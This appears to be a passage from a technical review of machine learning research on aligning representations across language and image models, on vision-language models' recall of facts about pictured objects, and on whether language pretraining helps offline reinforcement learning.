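Here $u_t$ is the word's embedding in the output layer. The table $J$ records how small changes in the middle layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. They then looked for a single rotation that turns one model's word directions into another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others. This is stricter than allowing any linear map, since a rotation can't stretch anything.

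The researchers used a rotation to map directions from four language models, including the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, into Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. When they mapped the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model identified an elephant. Across 24 pairs of objects and all four language models, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when the direction came from Qwen3-VL itself. When they placed two photographs side by side and added the direction to one half, it named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. A rotation fitted on wrongly paired words never worked.

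The direction did more than force a word into the answer. The success rate fell to 38% on photographs of unrelated things and 26% on plain gray images. Murphy and Brostow also asked questions that don't name the object, such as whether it has legs or wheels. The answers fitted the new object 74% of the time, compared with 17–21% when the prompt included its name.

The experiment provides limited evidence about vision for two reasons. Qwen3-VL learned from pictures together with text, and the researchers derived its word directions from the words it outputs, so some of the agreement is between two systems that both learned language. Simple word vectors, computed only from which words occur together in text, also changed the reported object in 51% of tests, so much of the structure that the rotation relies on is available from word statistics.

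A test with 19 image classifiers avoids the first problem, since these models learned to assign photographs to numbered classes and never processed text. Directions from language models raised the score of the intended class, but only by 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. From classifiers to language models, the effect was 20%. About two thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to related classes, so the direction for "husky" mostly represented something like "dog". Language still influenced the training, because the classes come from WordNet.

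In a test by Murphy and Brostow, training on unlabelled images did not bring the image models DINOv2 and DINOv3 closer to language models. They trained a linear classifier on top of 14 of these models, keeping the models' weights frozen, and compared the resulting class directions with word directions in language models. The share of common neighbours, corrected for chance, was 0.140. It was 0.174 when they gave the image models' inner layers random weights and retrained the classifier, and 0.014 when they shuffled the class names. The random version's score must have come from the architecture and the classifier, which had learned from human labels. Larger models also did worse.

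The same models' ordinary representations of the classes did resemble those in language models, with a score of 0.215. Murphy and Brostow conclude that word directions agree only if a model is trained all the way to a meaningful output, such as a word or a class. Without that training, an image model may represent pictures a little like a language model represents words, but not turn those representations into answers in a matching way.

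### From similar arrangements to shared concepts

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models doesn't settle what their internal states represent, a philosophical objection that applies to all the similarity scores. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state is active for dogs, and sometimes for a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't decide whether it means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". They think the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. Two models could therefore have the same neighbours for every picture and still use their internal states differently.

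By this standard, moving word directions between models is better evidence than any similarity score, because it tests how a model uses a state. The evidence for shared concepts is then strongest for everyday objects in models trained on captions. It is weaker for models trained only on labels, and for models trained only on pictures it supports only shared properties and broad categories. Chance and model size can't explain the whole match, since shared neighbours passed the shuffling test and wrongly fitted rotations had no effect.

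Human choices are harder to rule out as the source of the similarity between the representations. People choose what to photograph and which categories to label, and they write the captions and articles from which language models learn. An image model and a language model could both represent huskies as close to wolves because the animals look alike, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. Separating these explanations would require an image model trained on pictures that nobody had selected or labelled, such as footage from cameras placed at random.

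## Recalling facts about something shown in a picture

Image and language models partly agree about which things are alike, but a language model may still fail to recall a fact it learned from text when the subject is shown in a picture. Frozen's answer that the Wright brothers invented the airplane was a single example without a success rate. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of recall in 14 vision-language models.

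### Fourteen models tested by name and by picture

Venhoff and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a question about the thing in each picture without naming it, such as which country it is in. Each vision-language model first had to name the thing. If it got the name wrong, the researchers discarded the question, so that a failure to recognise the picture wouldn't count as a failure to recall a fact. If it got the name right, it answered the question from the picture, and its language-model backbone answered the same question with the thing named in the text. Testing continued until each model and its backbone had answered 1,000 valid questions.

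In the table, a "connector" is a small trained network that turns the output of an image encoder into embeddings for the language model. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no separate backbone because their developers trained them on text and pictures from the start. The name and the picture therefore go to the same model.

| Model | How pictures enter | From the name (%) | From the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
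| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Connector | 41 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Connector | 30 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Connector | 44 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | Connector | 41 | 36 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Connector | 68 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Extra attention layers | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Connector | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Connector | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Trained on both from the start | 77 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Trained on both from the start | 40 | 40 |

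Eleven of the 14 models did worse from the picture. The paper gives the losses as relative drops, so LLaVA-1.5-7B's loss of 11 percentage points appears as 36.7%. Neither Gemma 3 model lost any accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained four points. With 1,000 questions per model, chance could explain a difference of two to four points in a single model, but not the losses of 11 to 18 points in the LLaVA models or 12 points in Pixtral-Large.

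Scores are comparable only within a row, because each pair answered its own set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 41% as the backbone of LLaVA-MORE and 36% as the backbone of Llama-3.2-Vision.

The comparison has a more serious weakness for the LLaVA models. Their developers fine-tuned the language model along with the connector, but the original language model answered the questions that gave the name. Some of the loss could therefore come from forgetting during fine-tuning, as in the fine-tuned version of Flamingo. To rule this out, the same vision-language model has to answer both versions of the question.

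### One model, with and without the name

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues ran such a test in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025), using pictures of everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. They wrote two versions of each question. One names the thing, such as Stonehenge, and comes with an uninformative picture, for example random pixels. The other refers to it only as "the image" and comes with the real picture.

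They filtered the questions separately for each model, keeping only those where the model could name the thing in the picture and could answer when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer with an uninformative picture and no name, since it must have guessed those from the wording.

Seven models averaged 84.7% when given the name and 42.1% when given the picture. They included two InstructBLIP models, whose developers kept the language model frozen. The gap was largest for digits, where the models had to solve sums such as "the digit in the image + 17". They got 98.7% right when the digit was in the text and 31.3% when it was in the picture, although they could recognise the digit and do the sum. Addition doesn't require a stored fact about the digit, so the models seem to have difficulty using what they recognise for other tasks too.

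The filters make the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. A lucky guess when the model was given the name could help keep a question in the test, while the filters removed many questions that a model might have guessed correctly from the picture. This may partly explain why Ashok and colleagues report that every model lost more than half its accuracy, including GPT-4o, which lost only four points out of 77 in the test by Venhoff and colleagues. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, so the size of the gap for GPT-4o is uncertain. Both studies found a large gap for the LLaVA models.

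### The two steps of visual recall

Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap using the question of which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. When the question includes the glacier's name, a language model processes it roughly as follows.

1. The embeddings for the words "Perito Moreno Glacier" enter the first layer.
2. Feedforward networks in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the representations of those words, including that it is in Argentina.
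3. Attention in later layers moves the fact that the question asks for to the last token, and the model produces "Argentina".

Research on text-only models supports this order. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that information about a named thing is available at its name from the earliest layers, but doesn't control the answer until attention carries it to the last token.

With a picture, the model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall facts about it. In the LLaVA models, the embeddings from the connector point in quite different directions from word embeddings. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.06 to 0.08 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). According to Venhoff and colleagues, the glacier becomes recognisable only in the middle layers, after the input has already passed the early layers that look up facts. The model can still name the glacier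 when asked what the picture shows, because naming requires only recognition.

Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem. Text-only models have similar difficulty with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of the transistor?", because they have to identify the inventor before they can look up the mother. In an earlier study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Cohen and colleagues attributed the problem to too few layers remaining after the model had processed the picture. Venhoff and colleagues' explanation is more specific, since it predicts that supplying the output of the early layers should restore the missing facts.

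### Evidence that recognition comes too late

To find which parts of a model matter for recall, Venhoff and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the name or the picture, enough to change the answer. They then estimated how much each part would help to restore the original answer if it returned to its normal output:

$$a = \left|\sum_{d} G_d \left(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{noisy}}\right)\right|$$

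Here $H_d$ is one of the numbers that an attention or feedforward part produces for a token, and $G_d$ is how strongly a small change in that number affects the prediction. A high $a$ means that the part matters to the prediction.

In the text-only models, scores were high in the early layers at the words of the name and in the middle and late layers at the last token. When answering from pictures, the three LLaVA models examined used only the middle and late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or nothing, used both sets of layers. The estimate comes from 100 questions that each model answered correctly, so LLaVA can recall some facts without the early layers.

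The researchers then looked for the layer at which information about the picture becomes available. They paired each of 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with a question about the object shown. For every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the model's representation of the question. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply in the middle to late ones, but they did well throughout Gemma and Qwen.

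These classifiers use the question's tokens and not the picture's, so their results can't distinguish a model that recognises the object late from one that recognises it early but uses the picture late. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that PaliGemma, a model with three billion parameters, uses the picture late. They found that its image embeddings are already organised by meaning when they enter the language model, while word embeddings at that stage mostly resemble those of spelling variants. They think the early layers process the text and the model uses the picture near the end. But the study was small, covering mostly one model and 100 to 200 pictures, and its main task was counting the objects in a picture, which doesn't require recall.

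The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Venhoff and colleagues. For each of the three LLaVA models, they selected 100 questions that the model got wrong when shown a picture but its backbone got right when given the name of the thing pictured. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early feedforward networks for the name and copied them into the same layers of the LLaVA model. A picture has no name tokens, so they copied the outputs to the position they estimated would shift the answer most towards the backbone's. On average, this closed 35% of the gap between the LLaVA models and their backbones.

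Copying the same numbers to a random position recovered 16%. The alternative, back-patching, feeds the LLaVA model's own image representations from later layers into earlier ones, and it recovered 13%. If the model's later layers represented the glacier in the same form as its name, back-patching should have worked much better, so late recognition may not be the only problem.

The 35% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the positions knowing the backbone's answer and reported the range of layers that worked best. Even so, almost two thirds of the gap remained. Early layers clearly matter for the lost facts, but forgetting during fine-tuning could explain some of the rest.

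Ashok and colleagues applied the logit lens to a LLaVA model and found that when it answered correctly from a picture, the right answer began to gain probability in earlier layers than the wrong answer did in failed cases. They also trained a classifier to predict failure from the representation in layer 20. It was right in 93% to 99% of cases on their own four sets of pictures, but in only 64% on OKVQA, where always predicting the more common outcome would score 51%.

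### Recognition and recall in newer models

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the errors of four open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, by cause. They asked the models questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. A model counted as recognizing what was shown if it said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passed but got the question wrong, the researchers added the name to the question and asked again with the same picture. One model confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth but said that the moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, was native to the East Coast of North America.

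Adding the name of the thing pictured corrected the answer in 13% to 21% of all cases. No model answered more than 34.9% of the questions correctly from the picture when it showed a celebrity, landmark, logo or painting. These figures imply that a model needed the name for at least 29% of the facts it could give about things it recognised.

This share probably overstates the problem, because Vo and colleagues gave the models a second attempt only after a wrong answer. Changing the wording makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and their method counts only the improvements. Venhoff and colleagues counted both, which may be why Gemma-3-12B had no gap in their test. The recognition test is also fairly easy, since agreeing that a moth is a pale tussock moth takes less knowledge than naming it.

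The most common cause of failure was that the model didn't know the fact even when given the name, which a better connection between pictures and facts can't do much to fix. The model lacked the fact in about 37% of cases for the celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and in 51% to 64% for plants and animals. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model. On two tests, it correctly answered 6% and 11% of questions from a photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the thing.

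For models that reason at length before answering, recognition is now the main obstacle. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.8-27B. On average, 76.3% of their wrong answers came from misidentifying the thing in the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly, which corrected about 65% of all errors. Venhoff and colleagues would have excluded misidentifications from their test, so the two results concern different steps.

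Recognizing what a picture shows can depend on stored knowledge. One painting shows two bearded men in reddish robes, and a model that only described the scene took them for two doctors. The keys beside one of the men identify him as Saint Peter, if the model connects keys with that saint. Min and colleagues added a sentence about such a clue to the models' reasoning just before their first wrong guess. This raised the share of correct names by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. They used only things that a model had named correctly in some of eight attempts, so the necessary knowledge was already in the weights.

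In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested recall on 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other culturally specific things, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They scored answers by degree of correctness and kept pictures that a model failed to recognise.

| Model | Facts, from the name | Naming the picture | Facts, from the picture |
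|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 38.9 | 25.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

Recognition failures are common enough to explain the whole gap. If GPT-5.2 could answer only about things it recognised, and knew those no better than the others, it would score about 30 from the picture (44.6% of 67.7), less than the 40.2 it achieved. It probably does know more about the things it recognises, so this calculation doesn't rule out a problem with recall. Larger models improved much more at describing things from their names than at recognising them (about 29 points compared with 11, from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model).

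### Ways to narrow the gap

If a model reaches facts most easily through a name, writing the name down first should help. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that told the models to describe the picture, identify the thing in it, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. The backbones also reasoned before answering. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Picture, direct answer | Picture, reasoning first | Name, reasoning first |
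|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 18 | 35 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23 | 28 | 46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 48 | 45 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Reasoning reduced Pixtral-Large's gap from 12 points to one and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 16 to eight. It didn't help the smallest LLaVA model, which often produced poorly structured answers with this prompt. Better access to facts can't be the only benefit of reasoning, because Gemma-3-12B had no gap to close but still gained six points when given the picture and only one when given the name.

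Ashok and colleagues point out that this method makes every answer longer and more compute-intensive, and that a model may fail to mention the relevant object in a crowded picture. The method resembles answering through another language, which helped in the ECLeKTic experiments, where models also needed an intermediate step to reach a fact they had stored.

A general instruction to reason may not be enough. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in multiple-choice exam questions with generated pictures, about 4.6 per question, and tested 42 models. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points on average, with a drop of 10.1 points for models trained to reason and 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to solve the problem step by step didn't reliably help. The drop grew by about three points for one version of Qwen3-VL and shrank by about as much for another. Unlike the prompt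 Venhoff and colleagues used, this one didn't tell the models to identify the pictures first.

Leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 still showed the gap. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.2% with text alone to 88.7% with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.6% to 91.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 98.4% to 92.6%. Some of the loss may come from ambiguous pictures, since two people who had to pick the intended meaning from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. The longer input doesn't explain the loss, because nine models given the full text plus blank white pictures scored within a point of their text-only results.

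Teaching a model to name more pictures doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Nikandrou and colleagues took pictures that models had failed to recognise and applied several methods of knowledge editing, which makes small changes to a model to correct one piece of knowledge. The edited models usually gave the right name but still did poorly on questions about the history or use of the thing in the same picture, so the edits had taught them a name for the picture without connecting it to what they knew.

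Broader training worked better. Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures in ordinary training conversations and trained InternVL3-8B on them, along with LLaVA's fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on the exam questions with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its accuracy on the text versions hardly changed, from 74.1% to 74.8%. Training on the same conversations without the pictures gave 42.9% on the questions with pictures. The model already had most of the necessary knowledge and became better at using it when questions included pictures.

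Venhoff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Qwen2.5-VL, which has a connector like LLaVA's but lost little or no factual recall. Its developers trained it on over four trillion tokens of mixed data, far more than LLaVA received. Venhoff and colleagues did not vary the amount of training in one model, so other differences between the two families could be responsible. Models can clearly recall facts learned from text when shown a picture, and how many they can recall depends on how their developers connected the pictures to the language model.

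## Wikipedia pretraining for simulated walking and Atari games

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) retrained language models, including one trained only on Wikipedia, to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Knowledge from text has no obvious use in these tasks, and the robot data consisted only of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The models still did better than a network that started from random weights, and other researchers have since tried to find out why.

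### Turning behaviour into a sequence

In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to learn from recorded behaviour which actions bring the most reward. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into a prediction task much like next-token training. It represents each of the $N$ steps in a recording by three items and lines the steps up in order:

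$$(\hat{R}_t,\; s_t,\; a_t) \quad\text{for } t = 1, \dots, N, \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} r_k$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The return-to-go, $\hat{R}_t$, is the total reward from that step to the end. If the rewards in a three-step recording are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, each state is a list of 11 numbers and each action is a list of three. The transformer learns to predict each action from what came before it, usually over the last 20 steps.

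When the trained model controls the robot, future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a desired return instead. For Hopper, researchers typically ask for 3,600, slightly above the expert score of 3,234. The model then produces the kind of action that preceded high returns in the recordings, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

The Decision Transformer uses the same kind of transformer layers as GPT-2, so it can start from a language model's weights. Reid and colleagues replaced the word embeddings with three linear layers, one each for returns, states and actions, and replaced the output layer with one that produces an action. They then trained the whole network on the recordings, whereas Lu and colleagues had kept most of GPT-2 frozen in their tests on bit strings and images. The experiment therefore tests whether training on text provides a better starting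 point.

### The original results

Reid and colleagues used three simulated bodies that have to move forward: Hopper, a two-legged walker and a flat, two-legged "cheetah". Each had three datasets, recorded from a half-trained controller, from that controller's whole learning period, and from a mixture of half-trained and expert controllers. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The table gives the average score over all nine datasets.

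| Starting weights | Average walking score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| Text half of CLIP | 76.3 |
| Random (ordinary Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| ImageGPT, trained to predict pixels | 3.7 |

The small model has three layers, like the ordinary Decision Transformer, and trained for six hours on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Reid and colleagues ran each pretrained version three times, but they took the score of 74.7 from the original Decision Transformer paper.

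The gains on Atari were less certain. The models learned four games from 1% of a large set of recorded play, and were scored on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. GPT-2 beat the ordinary Decision Transformer on all four, with 287.8 against 267.5 on Breakout, 22.5 against 15.4 on Qbert, 111.0 against 106.1 on Pong and 3.0 against 2.5 on Seaquest. But the spread between GPT-2's three runs was 79 points on Breakout and 13 on Qbert, much larger than its lead in either game.

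Reid and colleagues also report much faster training. On the two-legged walker, the ordinary Decision Transformer took 3 hours and 14 minutes to come within two points of its best score. The small Wikipedia model took 43 minutes, and GPT-2 took 1 hour and 27 minutes despite being far larger. They timed the ordinary Decision Transformer with its original code but used their own code for the other two, so some of the difference may come from the software. They envisioned a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

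When they froze the body of the Wikipedia model and trained only the new layers, its average score on the half-trained recordings fell from 67.7 to 49.1. They think the model needs more adjustment to produce actions than to classify images. They had also added a training goal that pulled the robot inputs towards the nearest word embeddings, but removing it lowered the score by less than a point. If the model had used the meanings of words, bringing the inputs closer to word embeddings should have made more difference.

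The pixel-trained model's very low score of 3.7 probably reflects a failure of training more than a lack of useful knowledge. Reid and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence that movement resembles language more than it resembles images. But Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, found that the model's first layer norm produced very large training updates. The training procedure shrinks the whole update when it is too large, so the rest of the network changes little. Another group later started an Atari player from the same pixel-trained model but froze most of its weights. It scored 113.6 on average, close to the 117.7 of an ordinary Decision Transformer.

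### Random symbols instead of Wikipedia

The results for GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model leave open whether the text mattered. In *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain. To make the chain, they draw a random number $u_{ij}$ for every pair of symbols and turn it into the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$:

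$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_{ik}}}$$

An invented example with three symbols, A, B and C, shows the result.

| Current symbol | Random numbers | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.0 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| C | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 32% | 47% | 21% |

Starting from A, a program picks each new symbol using the probabilities in the current symbol's row, which might produce the sequence A, A, C, B, B, A. The transformer learns to predict the next symbol, just as it would with text. The best it can do is learn the rows of the table, since older symbols don't help.

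The real chain had 100 symbols and contained even less to learn. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, as in the example, each symbol has a probability of roughly 0.6% to 1.6% of coming next, so the sequences are close to noise.

Pretraining on the Markov chain data worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia. The researchers ran every version 20 times on 12 datasets. The average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain data. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 across runs, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

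These scores are lower than those of Reid and colleagues, who reported 74.7 without pretraining and 78.3 with Wikipedia. The main reason is that Reid and colleagues recorded the best score each run reached at any point in training, while the later study mainly reports the average of each run's last four tests. The later study also added a four-legged robot, Ant, whose high scores raise the study's average. The next table separates the two effects.

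| How the score was computed | No pretraining | Wikipedia | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues: best score, 9 datasets | 74.7 | 78.3 | not tested |
| Later study: best score, same 9 datasets | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.4 |
| Later study: final score, same 9 datasets | 59.5 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| Later study: final score, 12 datasets with Ant | 67.7 | 69.9 | 73.6 |

The final score is a better measure than the best score during a run. Finding the best score requires trying out the controller repeatedly, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Picking the highest of many noisy results also makes every version look better than it is.

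When both studies use the best score, their results for the network without pretraining are nearly the same, but Wikipedia pretraining added 3.6 points in the first study and 0.9 in the second. About half of this difference comes from one dataset, Hopper with recordings from a half-trained controller, where pretraining added 14.5 points in the first study and 2.1 in the second.

The speed advantage shrank as well. The later study counted the training steps each version needed to reach 90% of the ordinary Decision Transformer's final score. The ordinary version needed 14,100 on average, the Wikipedia version 13,200 and the Markov-chain version 9,600. The Wikipedia version also took longer per step because of the extra training goals Reid and colleagues had added.

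Changing the synthetic data made little difference. Pretraining on chains in which the next symbol depends on the last two or five symbols gave scores of 73.0 and 71.8, so more structure did not help. Random symbols, which cannot be predicted, still gave 71.3. Pretraining on the Markov chain for just 1,000 steps gave 70.5, about the same as 80,000 steps on Wikipedia.

The researchers then tried conservative Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, using a simple network that has no attention. Pretraining this network on randomly generated states and actions raised its score on the same 12 datasets from 78.0 to 84.9. The improvement can't have come from learning to relate distant tokens, because the network lacks attention, or from knowledge about robots, because the data was random. The researchers suspect that pretraining makes later training run more smoothly.

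### Attention to the latest input

Before the synthetic experiment, Takagi tested whether the benefit came from the way GPT-2 handles context. GPT-2 and a randomly initialised network of the same design received only the current step, without any history. GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper and the random network scored −0.2. Both scored about 48 on one of the other two bodies and about 69 on the other, although GPT-2 learned faster. Putting a single GPT-2 layer into the random network usually sped up learning on Hopper.

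Takagi concludes that text training probably gives the model "context-like information", which can substitute for the missing history. However, the experiment used only one run per condition, and the random network's score of −0.2 means it hadn't learned Hopper at all. The text-trained layers may have helped only by making a deep network easier to train.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more specific explanation. An attention head computes how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$ from their lists of numbers, $e_i$ and $e_j$, and a table of weights $A$:

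$$\text{score}_{ij} = e_i A\, e_j^{\top}$$

In some of GPT-2's heads, the numbers on the diagonal of $A$ are all positive and, on average, at least eight times as large as the others. When such a head compares a token with itself, the score is mostly a sum of positive terms, $\sum_k A_{kk}\, e_{ik}^2$. When it compares two unrelated tokens, positive and negative terms largely cancel. Each token therefore attends mainly to itself. The model predicts the next action from the last token, which is the current state, so these heads give that state the most weight.

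Zhao and colleagues call them Markov heads, because in a Markov process only the present matters for what comes next. Three of the 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer meet the definition. When the researchers switched off the heads one at a time, these three had the largest effect on the predicted actions. The argument doesn't depend on what the tokens stand for, so the heads behave the same way with robot data as with words.

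The same three heads still met the definition after training on the robot data. The training method kept the original weights frozen and learned only small additions to them, which makes this result less surprising.

If these heads explain the benefit, they should help with walking, where the body's current position and speed are almost enough to choose the next action, and hurt in tasks that need memory. Zhao and colleagues tested the second prediction with a ball that has to reach a goal in a maze. The model receives the positions of the ball and the goal but not of the walls, so it has to work out the layout from the path so far. The table gives the average score on nine walking datasets and the number of steps needed in the largest maze, where fewer is better.

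| Version | Walking score | Steps in the largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 75.3 | 195 |
| GPT-2 | 77.9 | 257 |
| GPT-2, with a trained weight for each head | 79.0 | 203 |
| Attention replaced by local filters, no pretraining | 79.3 | 288 |

GPT-2 helped a little with walking but needed about a third more steps in the maze. In the third row, a small added network decides how much each head counts. It reduced the influence of the Markov heads much more in the maze than in walking, which removed most of GPT-2's disadvantage there. The design in the last row combines only neighbouring steps and was never trained on text. It gained more than GPT-2 in walking and lost more in the maze, so favouring recent input is enough to produce both effects.

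Zhao and colleagues also penalised the Markov heads in the third version, so that training gave them less weight. The walking score fell from 79.0 to 75.8, about the same as without pretraining. They then started from GPT-J, which learned by next-token prediction like GPT-2 and has 50 times as many weights, but has no Markov heads. It scored 75.7, and the text half of CLIP, which also lacks Markov heads, scored 75.5. These averages come from three runs per dataset, and much of GPT-2's gain comes from a single Hopper dataset, but starting from a more knowledgeable language model clearly didn't produce better walking.

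An earlier result from Reid and colleagues fits this account. Giving their models 60 steps of history instead of 20 changed the average score by less than half a point, so there was little to gain from a longer history.

Markov heads can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining on a Markov chain may teach a transformer to attend to the latest symbol, because only that symbol helps predict the next one. But pretraining also helped when the symbols were completely random, which favors no particular kind of attention, and when the network had no attention heads. Pretraining probably makes the start of later training easier in every case, and GPT-2 also benefits from its tendency to attend to recent input.

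### The case for language pretraining

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shi, Liu and colleagues argue that Reid and colleagues had not made good use of the language model. Their system, LaMo, freezes GPT-2's weights and adds a small number of trainable ones, 0.7% of the total, to its attention layers. It replaces most of the linear input layers with small networks, and it can keep training to predict Wikipedia text while it learns to act.

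LaMo does best when recordings are scarce. With 0.5% of the usual data for the two-legged walker, it scored 66.9, compared with 16.7 for an ordinary Decision Transformer and 46.5 for the method of Reid and colleagues. It also did well in a simulated kitchen, where a robot receives a reward only for completing a step of the task. On three Atari games, LaMo averaged 226.0, compared with 182.6 for the ordinary Decision Transformer and 78.2 for the method of Reid and colleagues. That low score casts more doubt on the Atari gains Reid and colleagues reported.

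LaMo differs from the ordinary Decision Transformer in several ways, so Shi and colleagues also ran it with random weights in place of GPT-2's.

| Version | 12 walking tests | 9 kitchen and reaching tests |
|---|---|---|
| LaMo with GPT-2's weights | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| LaMo with random weights | 54.0 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary Decision Transformer | 44.0 | 23.3 |

About two thirds of the gain on walking and more than half of the gain on the other tests appear without any pretraining. This part comes from the larger network, the better input layers and the training method. The text-trained weights add about five points in each column, which is the best evidence that GPT-2's weights themselves contribute something, though each test had only three runs.

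What they contribute is less clear. Shi and colleagues pretrained one model with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia text with the words in random order, and another on normal text for a limited time. Both roughly matched or beat the ordinary Decision Transformer, but did worse than GPT-2 on some tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model with better language ability transfers better. But GPT-2 had trained on far more text than either, so its lead could come from word order or from the amount and variety of its training.

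The benefit also did not keep growing with language ability. A larger GPT-2 was only slightly better, and only in some tasks. LLaMA, a much stronger language model, gave no substantial improvement with any of several training methods, although limited computing power kept the researchers from exploring this further. They did not test synthetic sequences such as the Markov chain, so these might also have matched GPT-2 in LaMo. They attribute the benefit to GPT-2's ability to model sequences, which doesn't require knowledge of walking or kitchens.

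In *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Fewshot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, Yang and Xu (2024) extended the approach to new tasks. Their model receives a short piece of a recording that identifies the task, much as a language model receives a few example translations in its prompt. They started from DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights, and report higher rewards than earlier systems on tasks absent from the training data. They also added a training goal that helps the model tell tasks apart, so the language model can't account for all of the improvement.

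### Transfer in the other direction

If text and behaviour share some general structure, pretraining on behaviour should help with language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Offline Reinforcement Learning Help Natural Language Understanding?* by training small transformers on recordings of walking robots and mazes, then fine-tuning them on six English tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same. Average accuracy was 64.1% from random weights, 63.7% to 65.5% after pretraining on behaviour (depending on the recordings), and 67.4% after pretraining on Wikipedia.

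Nine of the 11 sets of recordings improved scores, but by at most 1.4 points, and scores on one of the six tasks often varied by about five points between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the order of events in the recordings, but their own control casts doubt on this. The average score was 65.4 with the original recordings of the two-legged walker, 65.9 with two of the three shuffled versions, and 64.5 with the third. The small benefit of pretraining on behaviour for language tasks, like much of the benefit of pretraining on text for walking, doesn't seem to depend on what the pretraining data contain.

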